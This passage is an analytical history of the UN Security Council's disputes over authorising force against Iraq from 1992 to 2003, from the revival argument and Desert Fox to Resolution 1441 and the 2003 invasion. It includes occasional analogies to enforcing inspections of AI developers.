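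The United States and Britain disagreed over who decides that Iraq has committed a serious violation. The United States held that a material breach by itself lifted the ceasefire's ban on force, as Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, told reporters in March 1998. According to The Guardian's *Full text Iraq legal advice* (2005), which reproduces the British attorney general's advice of March 2003, Britain had consistently held that the Council must assess whether Iraq was in breach, because the Council had set the terms. China, France and Russia denied that the old authorization to use force was enough.

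### The legal counsel's opinion of 1992

The British position matched the advice that Carl-August Fleischhauer, the UN legal counsel, gave Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali in August 1992 on the legal basis for using force against Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war, later published a summary of his written advice.

Fleischhauer accepted most of the revival argument. He found that Resolution 678 had limited purposes but no time limit, and that the Council had not ended it in Resolution 687, which affirmed the earlier resolutions on Iraq. The authority to use force would lapse once the Council was satisfied that Iraq had met all its obligations. Until then, the ceasefire was a conditional promise to stop fighting, which ruled out force for as long as its conditions held. A sufficiently serious violation could remove the basis for the promise, however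 much time had passed.

Fleischhauer then set two requirements: the Council had to agree that Iraq had violated its obligations, and it had to consider the violation serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. A statement by the Council's president on behalf of its members would be enough, without a resolution, but it had to make clear that the Council thought member states were justified in using any means they considered appropriate to bring Iraq back into compliance. Individual governments could never make this judgement themselves. Fleischhauer reasoned that because the authority had come from the Council, the decision to return to it had to come from the Council too.

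The opinion helped Washington and London less than it first appears to. Any permanent member could veto a resolution that met the two requirements, and any member, even an elected one, could block a presidential statement, because the Council issues these only if no member objects. Reviving the old authorization on these terms was easier than obtaining a new one mainly because members might accept softer wording. The opinion also bound nobody, since the UN legal counsel advises the organisation and not its member governments.

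Britain's law officers later adopted a looser version of the same test. In November 1997 the attorney general, John Morris, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that the Council must have stated that Iraq had breached the ceasefire conditions, and must consider the breach grave enough to undermine the ceasefire. Lord Falconer, the solicitor general, agreed. In their view, the Council could say so "in whatever language – whether expressly or impliedly", a qualification that became important a year later.

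### January 1993

The Council had called Iraq's conduct a material breach in Resolution 707 in August 1991, and its president had issued indirect warnings in 1992, but no strikes followed. On 7 January 1993, Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft from the Habbaniyah airfield, which inspectors used for short-notice visits. Around the same time, Iraqis crossed into the demilitarized zone on the Kuwaiti border and carried off weapons and equipment. The Council's president issued statements on 8 and 11 January that condemned a material breach of Resolution 687 and, for the first time, warned directly of serious consequences.

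On 13 January more than 100 American, British and French aircraft attacked air defence sites in southern Iraq. The next day Boutros-Ghali said that the forces involved "have received a mandate from the Security Council" under Resolution 678, that Iraq's violation of the ceasefire resolution had caused the raid, and that the action conformed to the Charter. The Iraq Inquiry reads this as an explicit acknowledgement that the 1990 authorization had revived. This is probably the best precedent for the revival argument.

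The episode does not fully meet the 1992 test. The Council found a breach and threatened consequences, but it did not say that the ceasefire had lost its basis or that states could use whatever means they chose. The targets also did not closely match the violations, which concerned inspectors' flights and the Kuwaiti border. The air defences had little to do with either. They threatened allied aircraft patrolling a no-fly zone that the Council had never expressly authorized. On 17 January the United States fired cruise missiles at an industrial complex near Baghdad that had served the nuclear programme. France had joined the first strikes, but within days it complained that an American raid had gone beyond the UN's resolutions.

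Zedalis doubts that 1993 established any right to use force without the Council's approval. The allies had struck without specific authorization, and he argues that if everyone had thought this lawful, he would have expected them to strike again when Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1997, but they negotiated instead. This seems thin evidence for a legal conclusion. Governments often hold back from force that they believe is lawful, and Zedalis concedes that the United States was preparing to strike and that relations among the Council's members had worsened since 1993.

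The 1993 strikes were easier to defend politically because all fifteen Security Council members had allowed the Council's president to issue the warnings, and the Secretary-General supported the strikes.

### Annan's memorandum and three resolutions

By November 1997 that agreement had broken down. Iraq was refusing to let Americans take part in inspections, and in Resolution 1137 the Council condemned Iraq, banned travel by the officials responsible, and expressed its "firm intention to take further measures". American and British officials cited this phrase as further support for their claim that they already had the right to use force. Kirgis records the obvious objection that the Council was describing what it intended to do itself.

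Iraq then kept inspectors out of presidential palaces, and in early 1998 the United States threatened an attack. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright promised a "significant" campaign, not a pinprick. About twenty states supported the threat, mostly politically, and Canada and Australia were the most vocal (White and Cryer 1999, *Unilateral Enforcement of Resolution 687*). Russia, France and China opposed military action, as did Egypt and Syria, which had been in the 1991 coalition.

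Kofi Annan, who had succeeded Boutros-Ghali, flew to Baghdad and on 23 February signed a memorandum of understanding with Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. Iraq again accepted Resolutions 687 and 715 and promised full cooperation. In return, diplomats would accompany inspectors into the palaces, an arrangement the press called "UNSCOM plus suits", and Iraq gained some prospect that sanctions would end.

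Annan and the French president, Jacques Chirac, both acknowledged that the American and British threat had helped secure the February agreement. Lobel and Ratner, two American lawyers who opposed the threat, suspected in *Bypassing the Security Council* (1999) that Annan's personal approach had mattered more, because earlier threats had often failed. White and Cryer argued that the threat needed the same authorization as an attack, because the Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it. They also noted that treaty law voids agreements obtained by unlawful threats, which on their reasoning would make the February agreement awkward to rely on.

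The Council endorsed the memorandum unanimously on 2 March in Resolution 1154 and warned that any violation would have the "severest consequences for Iraq". Zedalis recounts that some members had wanted to authorize force in advance in case Iraq violated the agreement, but the others did not agree. American officials still claimed they already had the authority to use force. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, considered the final wording less relevant than what members had said in private.

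Iraq restricted the inspectors again on 5 August. In Resolution 1194, adopted on 9 September, the Council stopped its regular reviews of sanctions and offered a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's disarmament once cooperation resumed. On 31 October Iraq instead halted all of UNSCOM's work.

Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1205, again unanimously. It condemned the October decision as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687, which was weaker language than the "material breach" of 1993 or the "severest consequences" of March. In the last paragraph the Council decided to remain in charge of the matter. The meeting record (United Nations, 1998) shows that members understood the resolution differently. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said before the vote that the draft did not imply the use of force. Kenya's ambassador said that nothing in it permitted action without the Council's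 clear authority. After the vote Britain's ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, said that a serious breach might revive the earlier authorization. His American colleague, Peter Burleigh, pointed to the words "flagrant violation" and said the United States had the authority to act.

The vote was unanimous because the text was ambiguous. Russia could support it on the reading that it did not authorize force, while Britain could treat it as the Council's finding of breach.

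### Butler's report

On 14 November Iraq promised full cooperation, knowing that an attack was imminent. The United States and Britain called off the attack but warned that Iraq would get no second chance and that, if it failed to cooperate, they would act without returning to the Council.

Inspections resumed within days. A month later the Council received two accounts of them, both described in the United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted* (1998). The IAEA reported that Iraq had provided "the necessary level of cooperation". Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Rolf Ekéus as head of UNSCOM, reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully and that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work.

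Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, complained that Butler had relied on five incidents out of 300 inspection operations. In one, Iraq had asked inspectors to respect the Friday holiday. In another, officials of the ruling party had demanded a written request before letting inspectors into their headquarters. A third concerned the air force's list of chemical bombs, which Iraqi officials had taken from an inspector in July. The low ratio is weaker evidence of cooperation than Hamdoon implied, because a government with something to hide can cooperate everywhere else. Greenstock argued that Iraq had obstructed precisely the searches for documents, sites and people that could lead to weapons.

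The two reports did not strictly contradict each other. The IAEA was mostly monitoring a nuclear programme whose history it knew well, while UNSCOM was still looking for evidence that Iraq denied having. But the reports show that "full cooperation" was a matter of judgement. Governments that split the inspection of AI developers among several agencies could expect similar disagreements, and would do well to decide beforehand whose finding counts.

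Annan forwarded both reports on 15 December. He said UNSCOM's presented a "mixed picture" and offered the Council three options. It could conclude that it did not yet have a sufficient basis for the comprehensive review, give Iraq more time to show its commitment, or hold the review anyway to establish what the inspectors had achieved since 1991.

The Council never chose. On 16 December Butler withdrew his staff from Iraq, and the IAEA, which depended on UNSCOM for transport and communications, had to leave too. Butler was defending his report to Council members in informal consultations that day when they learned that the bombing had begun. Lavrov complained that Butler had evacuated his staff without consulting the Council, and that journalists had seen the report before Council members did.

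President Bill Clinton said that a delay of even a few days would have let Saddam disperse his forces and protect his weapons, and that the United States did not want to start bombing during Ramadan, which began that weekend. These were real military and diplomatic reasons to act quickly, but acting on them meant not waiting for the Council, which had received the report only a day earlier.

### Operation Desert Fox

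The 1998 strikes lasted from 16 to 19 December, a little under three days. American and British forces fired more than 400 cruise missiles and flew several hundred sorties against about 100 targets. By the Pentagon's account, roughly a third of the targets were air defences and about a dozen were plants linked to weapons, mainly missiles. Most of the others were command centres, the security units that guarded weapons programmes, Republican Guard positions and airfields. Another was an oil refinery at Basra that the United States linked to smuggling.

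Britain described the aims in two slightly different ways on the same day. In the Council, Greenstock said the purpose was to degrade Iraq's ability to build and use weapons of mass destruction and to reduce the threat to its neighbours. Britain's *Letter dated 16 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 1998) said the strikes were also meant to force Iraq to comply with its obligations. Bombing could reduce Iraq's weapons capability and the threat to its neighbours for a while, but it was unlikely to bring compliance, because that meant working with inspectors who had just left.

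General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, estimated in January 1999 that it had set back Iraq's missile programme by one to two years, but nobody could check this on the ground. The strikes probably destroyed no significant chemical or biological stocks, since the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had already got rid of them. Iraq developed its two over-range missiles while the inspectors were away.

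### How the Council reacted

The Council met in public that evening, with the bombing under way. The table groups its members by their statements in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Security Council 3955th meeting* (1998).

| Position | Members |
|---|---|
| Carried out the strikes | United States, Britain |
| Supported them | Japan |
| Regretted the outcome but mainly blamed Iraq | Portugal, Slovenia |
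| Held that only the Council could authorize force | Brazil, Costa Rica, Kenya, Sweden |
| Condemned the strikes as illegal | China, Russia |
| Expressed regret without a legal judgement | France, Gabon, Gambia |
| Made no national statement | Bahrain (president) |

Few members defended Iraq's behaviour. Sweden's ambassador, Hans Dahlgren, said his government would have been ready to support military action as a last resort if the Council had decided on it, but objected that the Council had instead been presented with a fait accompli. Kenya's ambassador said his country had voted for Resolution 1205 on the understanding that it did not permit force, and that the attackers had disregarded this. France criticized the strikes more mildly than Russia or China did, and also regretted Iraq's lack of cooperation. Annan called it a sad day for the United Nations and for himself.

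Washington and London defended the strikes on different grounds. Greenstock told the Council that by condemning a flagrant violation in Resolution 1205 it had "implicitly revived the authorization to use force". Burleigh listed the resolutions that Iraq had breached and said that the coalition was exercising the authority of Resolution 678. He noted that the Council had found similar breaches before but did not claim that it had revived the authorization.

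Neither defence satisfies the 1992 test. The Council had found a violation on 5 November, but it had not said that the violation destroyed the ceasefire, and members had denied at the time that the text allowed force. The British case has a further problem, because Resolution 1205 condemned a decision of 31 October that Iraq had reversed on 14 November. Britain answered that Iraq had not kept its new promise, but the evidence for that was Butler's report, which the Council had not finished discussing. In effect, two governments ruled that Iraq was in breach on the basis of the chief inspector's report.

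The strikes might pass the looser test of 1997, if the Council can imply something that several members expressly rejected before voting. British lawyers seem to have known that this argument was weak. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general in 2003, recalled that his predecessors had considered the legality of Desert Fox "no more than reasonably arguable".

### The case for explicit authorizations

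Lobel and Ratner had nearly finished their article about the February crisis when the bombing began. They argued that any Council authorization of force should be explicit and state its purpose clearly, and that governments should read vague wording narrowly. They also held that an authorization should end when a permanent ceasefire takes effect, unless the Council expressly extends it. Under that rule, the authority to use force granted in 1990 ended in April 1991.

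They reasoned that "threat to the peace" has no legal definition, so only a political body can decide when a threat justifies war, and that powerful states deciding alone would tend to serve themselves. They compared the Council with the US Congress, which had lost much of its say over war because presidents inferred its consent from budget votes or silence. They also took the opposition of so many governments in February 1998 as evidence that the world did not consider Iraq dangerous enough to bomb.

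Their example from Korea is especially close to the Iraqi case. In June 1950 the Council recommended helping South Korea to repel an attack and to "restore international peace and security in the area", the same open phrase it used in Resolution 678. When the United States wanted to carry the war into North Korea, it sought support from the General Assembly, because the Soviet delegate had returned to the Council and would have vetoed any wider aims.

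The United States replied that this approach rewards the violator. Iraq had received a ceasefire in exchange for disarmament, and if the authorization had ended for good, Iraq could keep the ceasefire while breaking its promise to disarm. Others doubted that the Council could be so precise. The law professor Anthony D'Amato, writing about Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor, thought the demand for unambiguous authorization unrealistic, because states often approve of an action by not opposing it. The American lawyer Jane Stromseth saw some benefit in the vagueness of the resolution on Iraq's repression of the Kurds, because it let China acquiesce in a rescue operation that it would not have formally approved.

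Lobel and Ratner answer that silence is weak evidence of consent. A permanent member that abstains has chosen to let a particular text pass, but the Council may fail to condemn an attack simply because it cannot act. In December 1998 it plainly could not, since the United States and Britain could have vetoed any condemnation of their own strikes.

Their rule would have carried a risk in 1991, because the United States might have insisted on an explicit right to resume the war, and China or the Soviet Union might have refused it. But the Council had already adopted such a clause in Resolution 686, which kept the authorization in force during the provisional ceasefire. Because the authorization had no end date, it continued by default, at least in the American view, much as the embargo did. A coalition could try to avoid this dispute over a defiant AI developer by stating in its authorization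 who decides that a breach has occurred and when the permission expires, but its members would have to agree on those terms before they knew what the breach would look like.

### A year without a policy

The strikes ended UNSCOM's work in Iraq. On 21 December the Council debated for several hours, and its president could say only that it was "in the process of assessing its approach" (Haq 1998, *Unity on Iraq Hard to Find*). The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Quieter on Iraq as Security Council Begins Consultations*, a news report from the same week, describes Russia and France leading an effort to reshape UNSCOM or dissolve it in favour of less intrusive inspections. Russia also publicly demanded Butler's removal, and he left in June 1999. Iraq refused to readmit the inspectors or deal with UNSCOM.

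The United States fell back on sanctions and frequent air strikes in the no-fly zones. According to the summary in the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999), Ritter told a Washington forum in March 1999 that the bombing had hurt relations with important allies, whose support for further strikes was far from automatic. He had resigned from UNSCOM over weak support for inspections, so he did not favor leniency toward Iraq.

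The Council did not agree on a successor to UNSCOM until 17 December 1999, a year and a day after the 1998 strikes began. Resolution 1284 created UNMOVIC, which took over UNSCOM's disarmament mandate, assets and archives. Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes the text as a compromise between the United States and Britain, which wanted Iraq to meet its existing obligations, and France and Russia, which wanted the sanctions lifted. Eleven members voted for it, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained.

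Three of the five permanent members thus neither supported the new inspectorate nor blocked it, and Iraq had little reason to fear that they would enforce its mandate. The Council approved UNMOVIC's organisational plan in April 2000. In June, Ritter reported that Iraq had dismissed UNMOVIC as UNSCOM under another name. Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002.

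## Resolution 1441 and the failure to agree on war, 2002–03

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 12 September 2002, President George W. Bush challenged the UN to enforce its demands on Saddam Hussein and promised to work with the Security Council for "the necessary resolutions". Four days later Iraq agreed to readmit weapons inspectors. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002* concludes that Iraq was almost certainly responding to the speech. UNMOVIC could have returned without another vote, but the United States and Britain wanted one because they thought the 1999 inspection rules were too weak and hoped the Council would decide in advance what would happen if Iraq violated them. The Council agreed on stronger inspections after eight weeks, but it never agreed on war.

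### Eight weeks of drafting

Washington wanted Saddam gone, while London's declared aim was to disarm Iraq. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Tony Blair reconciled these aims by persuading Bush to give Saddam an ultimatum through the UN, backed by the threat of force. Bush also had domestic reasons to go through the UN. The British embassy reported in early October that about 60 per cent of Americans supported military action, but that support fell to 40 per cent or less without UN approval or allies and rose above 70 per cent with UN backing.

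The draft that the two governments began circulating on 25 September would have let permanent members ask to put their own people on inspection teams. It also provided for UN security forces to protect inspectors, and for zones in which Iraq could not fly or drive. Most importantly, it would have authorized member states to use "all necessary means", the phrase from 1990, if Iraq made any false statement or omission or failed to cooperate fully. A gap in an Iraqi declaration could have permitted a war without another vote.

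France and Russia objected at once. President Jacques Chirac wanted two steps: a resolution on inspections, then a decision on force if Iraq failed to comply. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, thought this dangerous because it would give France and Russia a veto over military action. He also argued that it made war more likely, since Iraq would take a mild first resolution as a sign of weakness. Greenstock, still Britain's ambassador to the UN, thought China, France and Russia would not accept the phrase "all necessary means". He warned London that proposing it publicly and then having to drop it would look like a defeat and weaken any later claim to legal cover.

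The United Nations' *Summary of the Security Council Debate on Iraq* (2002) describes a public debate held in mid-October at the request of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, which urged the Council to let inspectors return as soon as possible. By the end of the month the sponsors had dropped the phrase, and the argument moved to paragraph 4, on what would count as a further breach.

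On 2 November France proposed that an Iraqi failure to comply would be a further material breach "when assessed by the Security Council". Under that wording, no failure would have been a breach until the Council agreed that it was, so any one permanent member could have vetoed the finding. The Americans responded with a text that made the failure itself a breach, which "will be reported to the Security Council for assessment". Greenstock had just warned the American delegation that Russia, France and China were close to agreeing on a triple veto over this paragraph.

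The last changes, on 7 November, were to single words. France insisted that any breach go to the Council under paragraphs 11 "and" 12, where the sponsors had wanted "or", so that reports would come from the inspectors and not from individual governments. Britain kept an "or" in paragraph 12, which it hoped would still let a government make a report itself. Russia had "restore" replaced with "secure" in a phrase about international peace and security, removing wording that echoed the 1990 authorization.

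The Council adopted Resolution 1441 the next day by 15 votes to none. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reproduces the text. The Council decided that Iraq was still in material breach of its obligations but would have "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. Inspectors could immediately enter any site, including the presidential palaces, freeze the area around it, and interview scientists in private or abroad. If Iraq lied or obstructed them, the Council would meet to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences". ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* notes that this phrase was widely understood to include armed force, but the Council did not specify who would decide to use it.

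### One text, two readings

Governments argued about automaticity, meaning whether a resolution lets states use force in response to a breach without returning to the Council. In the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), the sponsors of Resolution 1441 and their critics agreed that it contained no automaticity, but they meant different things by the term.

The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution had no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and that a further breach would return to the Council for discussion. But he added that if the Council failed to act decisively, nothing in the text would stop a state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. Greenstock also promised a discussion, after which Britain would expect the Council to meet its responsibilities. France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, welcomed the resolution because the Council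 would keep control at every stage, judge how serious a violation was and decide how to respond. The United States and France therefore disagreed about whether going to war required a Council decision or only a Council meeting.

Most of the other members who addressed the point leaned towards France's view. Mexico's ambassador said that force required the Council's prior explicit authorization. Ireland's said it was for the Council to decide on any further action, and Colombia's said this was not a resolution to authorize force. Syria, the only Arab member, said it had voted in favour after the sponsors assured it that they would not use the resolution as a pretext for attacking Iraq. Sergey Lavrov, for Russia, asked colleagues not to give in to the temptation of "unilateral interpretation".

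The sponsors knew about the disagreement. On 6 November Blair told Bush that they should imply they would act even if another member vetoed action after a breach. The next day he told Vladimir Putin that a breach would come back to the Council for further discussion. The two statements were consistent because he had promised Putin a discussion, not a vote. The Iraq Inquiry calls the ambiguities "deliberate". They concerned how serious a violation had to be, who would judge it, and whether there would be a second resolution. Greenstock described the positions of the United States and of France and Russia as "irreconcilable".

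The bargain got inspectors back into Iraq within three weeks, with more access than they had ever had, and even Syria voted for it. But it also meant that the Council would argue about force after American troops had gathered in the Gulf. Governments drafting a penalty clause against an AI developer would be tempted to make the same bargain, since many more of them will sign a promise to "consider" a breach than a promise to act on one.

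### Powell's presentation

The military and inspection timetables did not match. American planners were considering military action from early January, but the Council had set no date by which inspectors had to finish. On 31 October Blair's foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, asked Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, whether a campaign might wait until the following winter. She did not rule it out, but they did not pursue the idea.

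On 7 December Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages, much of it old material. Straw had predicted in September that Saddam would answer such a demand with a huge document meant to split the permanent members. On 19 December Secretary of State Colin Powell called the declaration's omissions another material breach. Other governments wanted the inspectors to investigate first. The demand was also a trap, though neither side could see this clearly, because a truthful statement that Iraq had no stockpiles would have looked to Washington like the biggest omission.

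Powell put the American case to the Council on 5 February 2003. He spoke for more than an hour, showing satellite photographs and playing recordings of intercepted conversations, while the director of the CIA sat behind him.

| Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Iraq made germ weapons in mobile laboratories | The main source, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, told The Guardian in 2011 that he had invented the story |
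| Iraq held at least 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpile |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | The IAEA judged within weeks that they were probably for rockets |
| Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in chemical and biological weapons | The source, a captured militant, withdrew the claim in 2004 |
| Two Iraqi missiles exceeded the 150-kilometre limit | Correct |

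Intelligence analysts in Powell's department had marked dozens of claims in the drafts as weak, and his staff removed many but not all of them. Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that much of what the CIA had supplied or cleared for the speech was overstated, misleading or incorrect. In 2005 Powell called the speech a blot on his record.

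The speech moved American opinion more than it moved the Council. France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, replied the same day that the UN could double or triple the number of inspectors. On 14 February Hans Blix questioned one of Powell's examples, saying that the trucks photographed at a munitions depot could have been doing routine work. The other ministers could not check most of the evidence themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust the United States. A coalition that accused an AI developer on the basis of classified intelligence would also be asking others to trust it, and they would probably remember this case.

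### The second resolution

Blair needed another resolution more than Bush did, because British lawyers doubted that a war would be legal without one and many of his own party's members of parliament opposed the war. Bush agreed to seek one when they met on 31 January. According to a British record of the meeting, which the New York Times described in 2006, he promised to put his full weight behind the effort but said that war would follow even if it failed. The planners had tentatively set the bombing to start on 10 March.

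On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed that the Council decide that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. The draft did not mention force, because its sponsors meant to rely on the revived authorization of 1990. On 7 March they added a deadline, under which Iraq would have failed unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. Washington could have vetoed that conclusion, and Iraq would then have failed by default. The same kind of reverse veto had kept the embargo in place, but here it applied to a finding that the sponsors would treat as permission to invade.

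The sponsors could count on four votes, their own and Bulgaria's. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria opposed the resolution. To reach the required nine, the sponsors needed five of the six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. Blair hoped for nine votes even if France vetoed the resolution, because he could then claim majority support and call the veto unreasonable.

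American, British and French envoys all lobbied the undecided governments, and some of this effort was secret. On 2 March The Observer, a British newspaper, published a memo dated 31 January in which an official of the US National Security Agency asked British colleagues for help in a "surge" of eavesdropping on Council members. He named Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria, Guinea and Pakistan, and wanted to know how they were likely to vote and what might win them over. Chile demanded an explanation. Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, had leaked the memo. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004. It is hard to say whether the leak lost the sponsors any votes, since none of the six had promised one.

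On 12 March Britain tried to win them over with six tests that Iraq could pass within days. Saddam would have to admit on television that he had hidden banned weapons, and let at least 30 scientists leave the country for interviews. Iraq would have to surrender its anthrax or prove that it had destroyed it, finish destroying its Al Samoud-2 missiles, account for its drones, and hand over its mobile laboratories for destruction.

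Specific tests were a sensible answer to the vagueness of "full cooperation", and Iraq could have passed some of them, since it was already destroying the missiles. But it had no mobile laboratories to hand over and no proof of what had happened to the anthrax. Britain had based the tests on the same mistaken intelligence as Powell's speech, so Iraq could not have passed them all even if Saddam had wanted to. Chile proposed a similar list with a deadline of about three weeks, and the White House rejected it the same day.

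By then Chirac had said, in a television interview on 10 March, that France would vote no "whatever the circumstances". British ministers quoted these words for years as proof that France would have blocked any resolution. The French government replied that he had meant the draft before the Council that evening. The rest of the interview supports this, because Chirac also said that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not do their job. He did not think the draft had nine votes anyway. Russia's foreign minister said the same day that his country would also vote against it.

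The sponsors did not have the votes even before Chirac's announcement, but it probably hurt them, since an undecided government had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for a text that would fail. Bush, Blair and the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar, met in the Azores on 16 March, and the next day Greenstock told reporters that the sponsors would not ask for a vote. The invasion began on 20 March. Fry's *Remaining Valid* puts the invading force at about 173,000 American, British, Australian, Czech, Polish and Slovak troops.

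### How allied governments decided

The seven governments in the table all said that they wanted Iraq disarmed, and all were American allies.

| Country | Who decided | View of a further Council vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cabinet, then the House of Commons (412–149) | Sought it, then called it unnecessary | About 46,000 personnel |
| Turkey | Parliament (264–250, with 19 abstentions) | President and many members thought it necessary | Refused entry to American ground troops |
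| Germany | Chancellor Gerhard Schröder | Would not fight even with one | No troops, but let the US use its bases |
| France | President Chirac | Thought it necessary | No troops |
| Canada | Prime Minister Jean Chrétien | Thought it necessary | No troops for the invasion |
| Spain | Prime Minister Aznar | Sought it, then called it unnecessary | About 900 non-combat personnel |
| Australia | Prime Minister John Howard and his cabinet | Wanted it but called it unnecessary | About 2,000 personnel |

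British Prime Minister Tony Blair offered ground forces for American planning on 31 October 2002, a week before the Council adopted Resolution 1441. The Iraq Inquiry judges that he would have found it difficult to withdraw the offer. Nine days before the offer, his attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had told him that the draft resolution would not authorize military action on its own. Officials in New York apparently had not received Goldsmith's views when they finished negotiating the text.

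On 14 January 2003 Goldsmith advised Blair in a draft opinion that only a further Council decision could revive the 1990 authorization. He then spoke to Greenstock, and on 10 February to American government lawyers in Washington. They told him that the United States had refused throughout the negotiations to accept that a second decision was needed, and that France had known this. In his formal advice of 7 March he wrote that a new resolution was the safest course but that "a reasonable case" existed without one. He admitted that, apart from what the Americans had told him, he had little hard evidence of what France had accepted.

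On 10 March the head of the armed forces, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, asked for a plain statement that the war would be lawful. Within three days Goldsmith had decided that the better view was that it would be lawful. His argument still depended on a new Iraqi violation, so his office asked Blair to confirm that there had been one, and Blair's office did so on 15 March. Britain had told its allies for years that the Council must judge whether Iraq was in breach, but its own prime minister made that judgement. The cabinet never saw Goldsmith's advice of 7 March. On 17 March it received a short written answer to parliament, which left out the doubts in that advice.

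The Foreign Office's lawyers disagreed with Goldsmith. Their head, Michael Wood, had advised Straw in January that an invasion without the Council's authority would be unlawful, and Straw had replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it. Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. On 18 March, 139 MPs from Blair's Labour Party voted for an amendment saying that the case for war had not been made. It failed by 396 votes to 217, with most Conservatives backing the government. A prime minister does not legally need Parliament's approval to go to war, but Blair had indicated that he would resign if he lost the vote.

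The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered aid that included about $6 billion in grants. Most Turks opposed the war. The constitution allowed parliament to admit foreign troops only where international law made this legitimate, and President Ahmet Necdet Sezer argued that this required a new UN resolution. On 1 March more members voted to admit the troops than voted against, but the motion fell three votes short of a majority of those present. American ships carrying an army division's equipment waited off the Turkish coast and eventually sailed to the Gulf. Turkey opened its airspace after the war began.

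During his re-election campaign in the summer of 2002, Schröder ruled out German participation in a war, with or without a UN mandate. He still let American forces use their bases in Germany and fly over the country. Chirac's opposition seems to have hardened later. In December a French general had discussed a possible contribution with American officers, and in January Chirac told his armed forces to be ready for any eventuality. After the invasion began, Levitte said he had urged the Americans not to propose a second resolution because it would split the Council. He had suggested that the two governments agree to disagree, as others had over Kosovo in 1999. This sounds more like an offer to keep the quarrel quiet than proof that France thought Resolution 1441 sufficient, as supporters of the war claim.

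In February Canada proposed a compromise that would have given Iraq until the end of March to comply. Chrétien told parliament on 17 March that Canada would not join the war without a new resolution. Canada had bombed Serbia in 1999 without the Council's permission, so this was not a fixed principle. Canadian warships stayed in the Gulf on a separate counter-terrorism mission, and some Canadian exchange officers remained with American and British units. The American ambassador complained that Canada was indirectly helping more than most members of the official coalition.

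**Spain and Australia.** Polls showed about 90 per cent of the Spanish public against the war, but Aznar, whose party held a majority in parliament, co-sponsored the failed resolution. Howard sent forces to the region in January while saying he had made no final decision. In February the Australian Senate, which his coalition did not control, passed a vote of no confidence in him. He committed the troops on 18 March, relying on government lawyers who endorsed the revival argument.

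In most of these countries, the leader's political choice came before the legal conclusion. The lack of a UN vote made the clearest difference in Canada and Turkey. Blair also nearly lost the support of half his backbenchers because of it.

### The American legal opinion and the replies

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the president authoritative legal advice, issued its opinion on the day the Council adopted Resolution 1441. *Effect of a Recent United Nations Security Council Resolution* (2002), signed by John Yoo, makes two independent arguments. The first is that the United States could attack without the Council's permission, in anticipatory self-defence, if the president found an imminent threat. The second is that it already had the Council's permission, because the 1990 authorization was still in effect.

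For the second argument Yoo compared the Council's authorizations in seven conflicts. He argued that the Council ends an authorization only by stating that it is over or by setting an end date in advance, and that it had done neither for Iraq. In his view the United States could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach, so a finding by the Council was helpful but unnecessary. He held that the "final opportunity" and the promise of another meeting did not change the existing permission to use force, and concluded that the United States could suspend the ceasefire "at any time". This helps explain Negroponte's assurance the same day that there was no automaticity in the resolution. In the administration's view the resolution did not need any, because the permission to use force came from a different resolution.

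Yoo's rule about when authorizations end has the odd implication that governments might still fight North Korea under the June 1950 resolution that recommended helping South Korea. His own appendix lists that resolution as apparently never terminated. He noted that the Council had said explicitly in 1994, over Haiti, that it would decide when a military mission was complete, and he took its silence over Iraq to mean that states could decide. But the Council is just as explicit when it permits force, and in 2002 the sponsors of Resolution 1441 asked for the phrase "all necessary means" and did not get it.

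Some replies concentrated on the vote. Fletcher (2002), in *Did the Security Council's Recent Iraq Resolution Violate the U.N. Charter*, compared the joint statement in which China, France and Russia denied any automaticity to a narrow concurring opinion from judges whose votes a court needs for its majority. Each of the three could have vetoed an authorization and each denied giving one, so it is hard to argue that the Council gave one. Fletcher wondered whether the other members had accepted automaticity by not signing the statement, but the meeting record shows that Mexico, Ireland, Colombia and Syria all rejected it.

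Two days before the vote, Wood wrote to Straw that if the Council could not agree after a further breach, nothing would revive the 1990 authorization. His colleague John Grainger told Goldsmith that neither the Charter nor the Council's practice allowed governments to disregard an "unreasonable" veto.

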